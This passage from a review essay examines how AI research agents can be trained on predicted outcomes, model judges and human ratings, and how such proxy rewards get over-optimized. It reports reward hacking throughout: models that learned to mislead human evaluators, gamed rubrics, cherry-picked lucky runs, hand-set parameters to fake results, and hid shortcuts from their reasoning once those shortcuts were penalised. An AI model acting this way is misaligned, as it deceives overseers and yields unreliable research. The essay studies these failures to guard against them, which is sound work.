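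Lee and colleagues' main proof shows that a predictor that chooses by imagining how a program will run can't do better than the best possible chooser with the same task and code, because the imagined run adds no new evidence. The proof compares ideal choosers, and the researchers acknowledge that imagining the run might still help a real model make better use of the task and code. Pilot experiments are not subject to this limit because they produce new evidence.

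Learning to predict everything about a run can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a log records whether a program succeeded and whether each of ten irrelevant events happened. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and has each irrelevant event 10% of the time. Program B succeeds 30% of the time and has each irrelevant event 90% of the time. A crude predictor that must use a single rate for all 11 entries would learn (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11, or 16%, for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11, or 85%, for B. It would give B the higher chance of success and always choose it, even though A is the better program. Real language models are not this crude, but most of a training log concerns things other than the final score.

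Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general language models. Accuracy was 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training, though the training data included every competition in the test. On 91 pairs from another source, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a gap that could be due to chance. ForeCritic's accuracy rose to 95.2% on the 38% of pairs where it was most confident.

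ForeCritic was then used in three existing agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced running the candidate programs during the search, and in ForeAgent, it replaced a language model that chose which programs to run.

| Agent | Average time per task, original | Average time with ForeCritic | Average score, original | Average score with ForeCritic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 3,164 seconds | 725 seconds | 0.600 | 0.599 |
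| ML-Master | 3,711 seconds | 497 seconds | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 seconds | 884 seconds | 0.527 | 0.607 |

The time savings, from 4.4 to 7.5 times, are large and clear. The scores are harder to interpret because each agent tried each of the ten tasks once, and the averages combine seven tasks where a higher score is better with three where a lower score is better.

A training reward based on predicting which program will win can favor programs with lower average scores, as Lee and colleagues illustrate. Suppose one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with probability 51% and otherwise fails and scores 0. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. An agent rewarded for winning would learn to write the second kind of program. A reward based on predicted scores would account for the size of the difference, though Bansal and colleagues' results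 suggest that models underestimate large differences.

The two approaches are more similar under GRPO than they seem, because an error shared by all the attempts has no effect. Developers could also turn predicted winners into rewards, for example by scoring each attempt by the fraction of the other attempts it is predicted to beat. Lee and colleagues used ForeCritic only to guide a search, so their results don't show which kind of prediction is better for training an agent.

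### When real checks take months

World Model RL needs real results at every update. Yang and colleagues stopped each program after 20 minutes, so waiting for results never delayed training for long. If each result took three months and every update waited for one, their method would save computing but hardly any time.

Developers could instead keep training on predictions and apply the real results when they arrive. Suppose an update takes an hour and an experiment takes three months. A run with 659 updates, like the Faraday run described earlier, would end after 27 days, about two months before the first real result.

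The first results would also come from experiments that the agent no longer proposes. Suppose 5% of the agent's early ideas use a technique that the predictor overrates, and training raises that share to 80% before the first results arrive. A random sample of 100 early experiments would include about five that use the technique, perhaps too few to reveal the problem.

Developers can still use late results to train the predictor, because the results remain true even when the episodes are too old to be a good guide for updating the policy. They could therefore work in rounds. In each round, they would train the agent on predictions for a while, run a varied sample of its latest proposals in parallel, and use the results to retrain the predictor. With three-month experiments, this allows four rounds a year.

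It is hard to decide how far to train in each round, because short rounds waste most of the year and long ones give the agent more chance to exploit the predictor's errors (over-optimization). Pilot experiments could give some warning of this between rounds. Developers could also train only on predictions the predictor is confident in, just as ForeAgent relies only on confident predictions when it uses ForeCritic to eliminate programs. But a predictor that was well calibrated on last season's ideas may be confidently wrong about the new ones.

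### Experiments that would settle the question

Developers could measure the effect of late corrections without running any slow experiments. They would repeat Yang and colleagues' training on 20-minute programs but withhold each real result for a set number of updates. In a run of 500 updates, one agent would get its corrections at once, another after 10 updates, a third after 100 and a fourth never. A fifth would train in rounds, with the same number of real checks. They would then run all five agents' programs on new competitions and compare the true scores. If a delay of 100 updates did little harm, developers could probably use predictions to train agents on much slower research. If that agent did no better than the one with no corrections, developers would have to stop and wait for results.

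The comparison should be repeated with a predictor known to favour one style of program, because the existing correction can't remove that kind of error. Another set of runs, using predicted winners instead of predicted scores as the reward, would show which works better.

To test separately whether predictors work on slow experiments, laboratories could record predictions for pairs of experiments that are about to begin and will take several months, then publish every result. About 85 pairs would be enough to distinguish a predictor that is right 65% of the time from a coin flip, and all of them could run at once. The laboratories should also ask experts for predictions, and report results separately for experiments that closely resemble earlier work and those that don't.

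## Whether judges and experts can score research before its results are settled

An outcome predictor needs a number to predict, such as a model's final error. Many research projects never produce one number that shows whether they succeeded, so someone has to read the work and judge it. A judge can do this even when only a plan exists.

Model judges score the same work fairly consistently, but they have agreed only weakly with experts, who often disagree with one another. Experts did prefer the research plans written by a model trained on a judge's scores, but nobody has carried out those plans to see whether they lead to better results.

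### Turning papers into rubrics

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. For each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model kept the ten best criteria.

One of the problems is to design an automatic system that improves the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Some criteria in its rubric repeat requirements stated in the problem, such as working without manual help, while others add requirements the problem leaves out, such as deciding when to stop editing. One criterion is trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, which was the approach used in the paper the rubric was extracted from. A grader using such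 a rubric may therefore mark down a good plan that uses a different approach.

The policy, Qwen3-30B, reads only the problem and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan with the rubric and a summary of the paper's solution in front of it, which makes grading easier than writing. For each criterion, the grader also lists any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or needless expense. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. The reward is

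reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, but the same plan stretched to 800 words earns −0.4. GRPO then compares eight plans for the same problem.

In tests on a smaller model, graded by Claude 4 Sonnet, this training raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share was 20.9% when the grader used in training had no specific rubrics and 19.8% when it had no list of general faults. Training the model to imitate the summarised solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, though the summaries themselves met 24.1% of the criteria.

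### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 problems. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. The experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan.

| Which plan is better? | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
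| --- | --- |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates more soundly | 72.5% |
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Is clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| Is more feasible | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to follow, and they scored only slightly higher on average (7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31). The experts only read the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results is a prediction. A plan that is too complicated to finish might produce no results.

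All three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 problems, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 and the original's for 2. If each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the problem, we would expect about 34 and 3. The experts therefore shared a general preference for the trained model, but there is little sign that they agreed on which problems it handled better. Tied scores may have hidden some agreement. This matters for training because a reward has to distinguish between plans that the same model wrote for the same problem.

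A jury of three leading models also compared the plans. Its agreement with the experts, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.297. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If the jury and the experts each chose the trained model's plan 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). A kappa of 0.297 would then mean they agreed on about 70% of pairs.

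The approach may be most useful in medicine, where developers can't let an agent learn by trial and error on patients. A copy of the model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning problems. This suggests that it learned some general features of good plans, although only the jury scored that test.

### The judge that trained Faraday

Faraday's judge scores finished replications instead of plans. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that it would focus on the paper's claim rather than details such as the range of an axis. Each rubric describes the work that deserves a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, one paper compares two kinds of neural network on a timing task. An agent that trains only one of them scores 0 on following the paper's method, while an agent that builds both correctly and tests them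 at several time intervals scores 1.

To check the judge, 20 researchers produced 117 rankings of episodes. Falck and colleagues compared rankings using *Kendall's τ*:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one researcher ranks four episodes A, B, C, D, which form six pairs. A second ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five pairs and disagree only about A and B, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A third ranks them B, A, D, C and disagrees with the first about two pairs, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

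| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of a simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

The simpler judge was the same model with one set of instructions for every task. These figures come from 76 of the rankings, each covering six episodes, on ten tasks. Falck and colleagues chose the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, because finding out which judge is closer to people requires cases where they differ. When the judges order a pair differently, one of them must be wrong, so 0.19 probably understates how well the rubric judge agrees with people on ordinary tasks. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the pairs the judges disagreed about, which could be chance (*p* = 0.109).

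Still, 0.19 is low. Suppose people share an underlying opinion and disagree only because of random errors. A judge that matched the shared opinion perfectly would agree with each person more than two people agree with each other, because only the person's ranking would contain errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the judge's τ with a single person would be about 0.47.

The other 41 rankings each compared one episode from Faraday, one from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues included only sets in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of the 41, compared with about 14 expected by chance. So people usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead, but this doesn't show how often they would prefer Faraday in general, because the sets were selected for that lead.

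### Consistent judges can be wrong

Averaging three runs of the rubric judge reduced noise about as much as averaging eight runs of the simpler judge, but averaging can't remove errors common to every run.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would always agree but would not be choosing the best papers. A consistent error like this would harm training in the same way as a predictor's bias towards one style of solution.

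*APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can review papers more consistently than human committees do. But models from different families sometimes agreed less than random decisions would. Some of the consistency may therefore come from tendencies that related models share.

### How much reviewers agree

Developers could instead use people's ratings as the reward. The best evidence on how reliable those ratings would be comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which has twice had two separate committees review the same tenth or so of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

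| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Different decisions expected at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. This is a drawback for training research agents, because the aim is often to find the few best ideas.

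*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public reviews that a different committee would have changed 20% to 25% of decisions at ICLR, another leading conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend over time. The method underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be higher.

Individual reviewers are less reliable than committees. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions and found that a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time. *FARS* (2026) reports that people reviewing papers written by an automated research system disagreed about as much as conference reviewers do.

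Averaging several ratings helps. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two separate panels of *k* reviewers should have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In 2021, the committees' average scores before discussion had a correlation of 0.575, and Huang found that papers usually had four reviewers. From these figures, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.25 between two single reviewers, 0.50 between two panels of three, and 0.80 between two panels of twelve.

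Raters who know the work better may not agree with each other more often. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

### Whether early ratings predict later results

Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. The difference may be partly due to the narrower range of scores among accepted papers, which lowers a correlation.

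Citations are also a poor measure of quality. They depend heavily on how prominent the researchers and the venue are, and they take years to accumulate (Trehan and Chopra, 2026, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*).

Judging a plan is harder than judging a finished paper with results, which is what the conference reviewers did. In a small test by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas from descriptions alone. We therefore have little reason to trust the prediction that the trained model's plans would lead to better results.

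Trehan and Chopra studied an even earlier decision, choosing what a project should do next. They offered people and models two directions, one recommended by the project's researchers and one taken from a similar paper. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of answers matched the researchers' recommendation. Eight models chose the recommended direction whichever option came first for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random choices. The human and model results aren't comparable because people saw each pair in only one order. Nobody knows which directions would have worked better, so the test measures agreement with the researchers rather than good judgment.

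This evidence suggests using early ratings mainly to penalise clear faults, such as a missing control group, and using real results to choose between promising projects. Ratings made partway through a project might be more accurate because the rater could see some results, just as pilot experiments helped the predictors that Foster and colleagues tested. None of these rating studies asked people to score projects at that stage.

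### What human ratings would cost

Falck and colleagues paid £150 for each ranking of three or six episodes, which is £25 to £50 per episode. The table shows what whole training runs would cost at these prices.

| Episodes rated | Six episodes per ranking | Three episodes per ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37,000 | £0.9 million | £1.85 million |
| 52,720 (Faraday's full run) | £1.3 million | £2.6 million |
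| 52,720, with three raters each | £4.0 million | £7.9 million |

Bonuses would raise these prices by as much as a fifth. Ratings also take time. If people needed a day to rate the episodes for each update, Faraday's 659 updates would take 1.8 years, even though each episode lasted no more than an hour.

Both problems matter less as projects get longer. A day's wait adds little to a three-month project, and twelve ratings at £50 each would cost £600, a small fraction of what many such projects cost.

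For shorter tasks, developers could have people rate a sample of episodes and use the ratings to correct a model judge, much as Yang and colleagues used real results to correct their predictor. Collecting twelve ratings for each of 527 episodes, which is 1% of Faraday's run, would cost roughly £160,000 to £320,000. The sample would have to include recent episodes throughout training, because the judge's errors may change as the agent's work changes.

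### Guiding an agent while it works

People can also help during an episode instead of scoring it afterwards. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two people guide an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet through 18 AI research tasks, in runs that could last more than 30 hours. The guides might check on the agent every ten minutes while it wrote a training program, but only every six hours while the program ran. The agent received their advice after its next action, so it never had to wait for them.

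The guides tried to give advice that would apply to other tasks. For example, they would tell the agent to read a program's instructions instead of telling it the correct settings. Software then marked steps that had caused errors, and a language model marked steps that went against the guides' advice. Fu and colleagues trained GLM-4.5, an open model, to imitate the remaining steps. They tested it on 20 other research tasks, where a score of 0 means matching the baseline and 100 means matching or beating a reference solution.

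| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 before training | 11.85 |
| Trained on episodes without guidance | 12.66 |
| Trained on guided episodes, bad steps included | 18.46 |
| Trained on guided episodes, bad steps excluded | 21.86 |

The original model stopped improving after about four hours on a task, while the model trained on guided episodes kept improving for up to 16 hours. The trained model had also learned to let jobs finish on a task where they lasted more than an hour. On the same task, the original model checked after 30 or 60 seconds and shut down a program that was still loading.

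The results come from one training run per version, and ten of the 18 training tasks drew on the same papers as the test tasks, though the tasks were different. Part of the benefit of guidance came from preventing a large drop in scores on tasks that involve creating extra training data. Training without guidance lowered the score on these tasks from 25.49 to 6.87, while training with guidance lowered it to 23.27. This difference accounts for almost half of the 9.2-point gap between the two versions.

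Fu and colleagues used guidance to produce better examples, not as a reward. But each correction marks a point where a person thought the agent was going wrong, and developers could use it to assign credit before the project ends. They would need to be careful not to treat silence as approval, because someone who checks every six hours will miss some mistakes.

### Experiments that would settle the question

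Researchers could start by carrying out plans like those that Goel and colleagues collected. For each problem, one team would follow the trained model's plan and another the original model's. Both teams would have the same budget, and neither would know which model wrote its plan. If the trained model's plans led to better results on 70% of problems, about 50 problems would be enough to distinguish this from chance.

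A second study could test when ratings become useful. Laboratories would choose about 200 projects that they already planned to run, each lasting several months and ending in a measurable result. Twelve experts and a model judge would rate each project's plan, then rate the project again after one third and two thirds of the work. With 200 projects, researchers could detect a correlation of about 0.2 between early ratings and final results. They should also check whether the ratings add information beyond an outcome predictor's forecast from the same evidence.

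Even accurate ratings may become less accurate once an agent trains on them. To test this, developers could train three copies of an agent on machine-learning tasks that take under an hour. The first copy's reward would be the real result, the second's would be a model judge's score, and the third's would be that score corrected using a sample of human ratings. They would then compare the real results of all three on new tasks. If the third copy came close to the first and clearly beat the second, it would be worth paying experts to rate projects whose real results take months.

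## Whether proxy rewards favour work that only looks good

A judge that agrees with experts may stop agreeing with them once an agent has trained on its scores, because training leads the agent to the cases where the judge is wrong. Researchers have measured this in models that answer medical and science questions. There is less evidence from research projects, but it suggests the same effect. Several safeguards reduce the problem, though nobody has tested them on projects whose real results take months.

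### How over-optimization happens

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, much as Yang, Sarwar and colleagues did for predicted scores. The judge might be biased toward long answers, or toward answers that include assurances of their own correctness. Over-optimization begins when training raises the bias instead of the quality.

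Suppose an agent writes three kinds of research report and a judge scores them. Careless reports deserve a score of 0.2 and get 0.3. Sound reports deserve 0.7 and get 0.7. Misleading reports, which present the luckiest of many runs as typical, deserve 0.1 but get 0.9. At first only 1% of reports are misleading, so the judge ranks nearly every pair of reports correctly. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by *e*^score, using the judge's score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

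| Rounds of training | Careless | Sound | Misleading | Judge's average score | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.15 |

For the first ten rounds, training mostly replaces careless reports with sound ones. After that, hardly any careless reports remain, so the judge's average score can rise only if misleading reports replace sound ones.

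Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of curve in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller models to imitate it as proxies. When they used a proxy to pick the best of many answers, the true score changed by

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true score peaks at *d* = 5 and is back where it started at *d* = 10.

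Human evaluators can also be misled by work that only looks good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made it more convincing without making it more often correct. Evaluators had a few minutes per answer, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming problems.

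### What happens when the judge uses a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel also graded the trained model's answers, but its grades played no part in training.

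Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

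GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria on the original model's answers. A judge can therefore look fairly accurate before training and still give mostly false credit for what the model learns later. In a third of the errors, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

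Even with the better judge, training made the answers worse overall. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers with more claims tended to get higher rubric scores, but they did not show that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each version only once and relied on models for the final verdict. But a research rubric could easily have the same imbalance,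 rewarding a plan for every control experiment it mentions and deducting nothing for a comparison that could never fail.

### Why slow results make it worse

If developers can see the true score fall, they can stop training and keep the best earlier version. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using scores from GPT-4o-mini, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on a separate test every 20 updates. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

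When the independent check is a three-month experiment, a training run can end before the first result arrives, as in the earlier example of training on predictions.

Results that arrive during training can also be falsely reassuring. In the example with three kinds of report, suppose real results come 20 rounds late. At round 30, developers would have true scores only for rounds 0 to 10, which rose from 0.39 to 0.60. They would conclude that training was working, although the current reports average 0.15. More training on the same judge wouldn't help, just as more training couldn't remove the bias term in the limit that Yang, Sarwar and colleagues proved for predicted rewards.

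Mahmoud and colleagues propose a faster warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers, then compute how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of when the panel's rubric score peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising.

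Developers of slow research agents could compute this gap at any time. It can show them that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is a bad guide to quality. In the runs with the better judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though the panel, judging without rubrics, thought the answers had got worse.

### Research ideas that do worse when someone tries them

Reviewers can overrate research ideas even when nobody has trained a model on their ratings. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and experts had written 19. The researchers carried out the ideas and wrote short papers on them. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then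 scored the papers from 1 to 10, and the study compared these scores with earlier ones for the ideas alone.

| Score | Before the work | After the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started well ahead of the experts' and finished behind, though with 43 projects the final gap could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas' ratings fell further is much stronger (*p* = 0.003 for effectiveness). A developer who had used the early ratings as a reward would have trained a model to produce more ideas like Claude's, which turned out no better than the experts'.

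Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed, and they rarely mentioned weak baselines, missing analyses or high computing costs. Afterwards, they had results and could see these flaws. Some AI ideas had also impressed reviewers because they included plans for studies with native speakers or other human raters. In six projects, the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

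The study covers only one type of idea and a model from 2024. Claude had not been trained on these reviewers' scores, so the gap existed before any such training, which could widen it.

### Earning the reward by repeating the question

A rubric can also give credit for work the agent hasn't done. If a question requires a system to run without human help, and one criterion is that the plan meets this requirement, the agent can satisfy the criterion by repeating the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this criterion leakage. They gave a language model each question with its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone.

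| Set of rubrics | Criteria inferable from the question |
| --- | --- |
| PaperGym's training set | 3.7% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues' machine-learning plans | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues' plans from other papers | 34.1% |

PaperGym reduces leakage by taking the question from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answer behind the rubric from its method and experimental design.

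Leakage gives a model an opportunity to cheat, but it does not show that any model has done so. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that paraphrasing can earn reward, but they did not report training a model that learned to exploit this. Goel and colleagues' grader also gives no credit for vague claims, which should make repetition alone less likely to earn reward. Some overlap is reasonable, because a good plan should meet the requirements in the question.

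Low leakage did not prevent other kinds of gaming. The PaperGym team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in two stages, first by having it imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then with GRPO on rubric scores. After the first stage, judges preferred its plans to the untrained model's for novelty in 63.2% of comparisons and for scientific soundness in 72.0%. After the second stage, novelty rose to 80.0% but soundness fell to 62.1%. The researchers attribute the fall partly to reward hacking, because the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria and the added complexity made them worse. In addition, nearly two thirds of the criteria concerned the novelty and design of the method, so training rewarded those more than the experiments.

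### Why penalising admissions can backfire

Language models often mention a shortcut in their written reasoning before they take it, which gives developers a chance to catch it. But a training run at Google suggests that penalising models for mentioning shortcuts teaches them to leave the shortcuts out of their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which the software accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning,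 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

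This could happen to research agents even if no one adds a penalty on purpose. If a judge reads an agent's private reasoning, finds an admission that the agent kept only its best run, and lowers the score, it penalises the admission as well as the act. An agent that does the same thing without admitting it may score higher. In Epoch AI's test, models reran experiments until luck improved the score, and they already mentioned this little or not at all in their write-ups. Developers could keep the reasoning from the training judge and have a separate monitor read it, without using the monitor's findings as a reward.

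### The case for judging whole episodes in hindsight

Falck and colleagues are more optimistic about judges. They argue that an automatic test has to be specified in advance, which gives an agent a fixed target to exploit, while a judge that looks at the whole episode afterwards can respond to whatever the agent did.

Some of Faraday's behaviour fits this. In one task, a neural network has to learn to produce a precisely timed signal. When training failed, the coding agent working for Faraday tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, which was the point of the original experiment. GPT-5.5, working without Faraday, chose starting parameters that pushed the network towards the expected behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed it. Another task tested whether an agent can transfer skills it has learned. Claude Opus 4.8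 gave the agent the skills, while Faraday had the agent learn them.

The examples come from tasks where the judge gave Faraday its largest leads, so they are not typical. The judge rated Faraday only about the same as Claude on scientific integrity. Falck and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this kind of training reduces reward hacking at scale.

The argument is right about specific tricks. A loophole in an automatic test works every time, whereas a judge may notice the trick on the next attempt. But the same model, with the same kind of instructions, scored every Faraday episode, and an agent can learn that model's general preferences. The judges in the rubric experiments also graded finished answers, and the models being trained still learned to exploit them. Faraday's judge could also inspect files and run code, which may matter more than judging in hindsight.

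### Safeguards for the judge

Falck and colleagues didn't show Faraday its rubrics, hoping this would encourage good work in general instead of attention to particular criteria. Hiding a rubric prevents an agent from copying its wording, but the agent can still infer from its scores what the rubric rewards. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained couldn't see its rubrics either, but over thousands of questions it could still learn that longer and more complete answers usually scored higher.

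Changing the criteria during training gives an agent less chance to learn how to exploit them. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly dropped 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update. They scored all the attempts in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria so that the scores were comparable. On science questions, dropping 50% raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. When several criteria reward nearly the same thing, dropping criteria independently often leaves at least one of them in place. If each of three similar criteria has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which helped further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

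A judge that can rerun code is a stronger safeguard because it can catch invented numbers and results written directly into a program. It is less useful against a result that is real but lucky, unless it repeats the experiment with new random choices. Faraday's judge had ten minutes to inspect an episode of up to an hour. The same proportion of a three-month project would be about 15 days. Developers could have the judge rerun only a sample of the results, but if two of 20 are false and it reruns five at random, it will miss both 55% of the time.

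Using different judges for training and evaluation reveals when an agent is exploiting the training judge, but doesn't prevent it. This need not be expensive, because the evaluation judge can be used sparingly. Yang, Guo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, only for periodic tests. The evaluation judge should come from a different model family and should sometimes work without the rubric, since the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found did not show up when the same panel scored with a rubric. Judges can still share mistakes, and if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that the evaluation judge scores highest, they are optimising against that judge too.

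A delayed audit is the only one of these checks that uses the real result. Developers would choose a random sample of episodes, wait for the experiments to finish or have someone repeat them, and penalise misleading reports. In the example with three kinds of report, suppose audits cover 5% of episodes and always find the truth. A misleading report earns 0.9 in the other 95%, which contributes 0.855 to its average reward. To bring that average below the 0.7 for a sound report, the reward for a misleading report caught by an audit would have to be below −3.1. Such rare, large penalties would make training noisier, and they could also fall on honest reports, because honest researchers' findings sometimes fail to repeat too.

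The penalty also has to reach the agent during training. An audit that changes the agent's parameters only after the run ends can't affect its behaviour during that run, unless earlier training has taught it to avoid such penalties. When results take months, audits are therefore more useful for correcting the judge between training rounds and for deciding whether to release an agent. The reports to audit have to be selected at random, because an agent can learn which kinds people choose to check.

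### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent may set up a deception early, for example by choosing a weak baseline in the first week so that its own method looks good in the sixth. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving the early choice credit for the later score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, proposes removing that credit.

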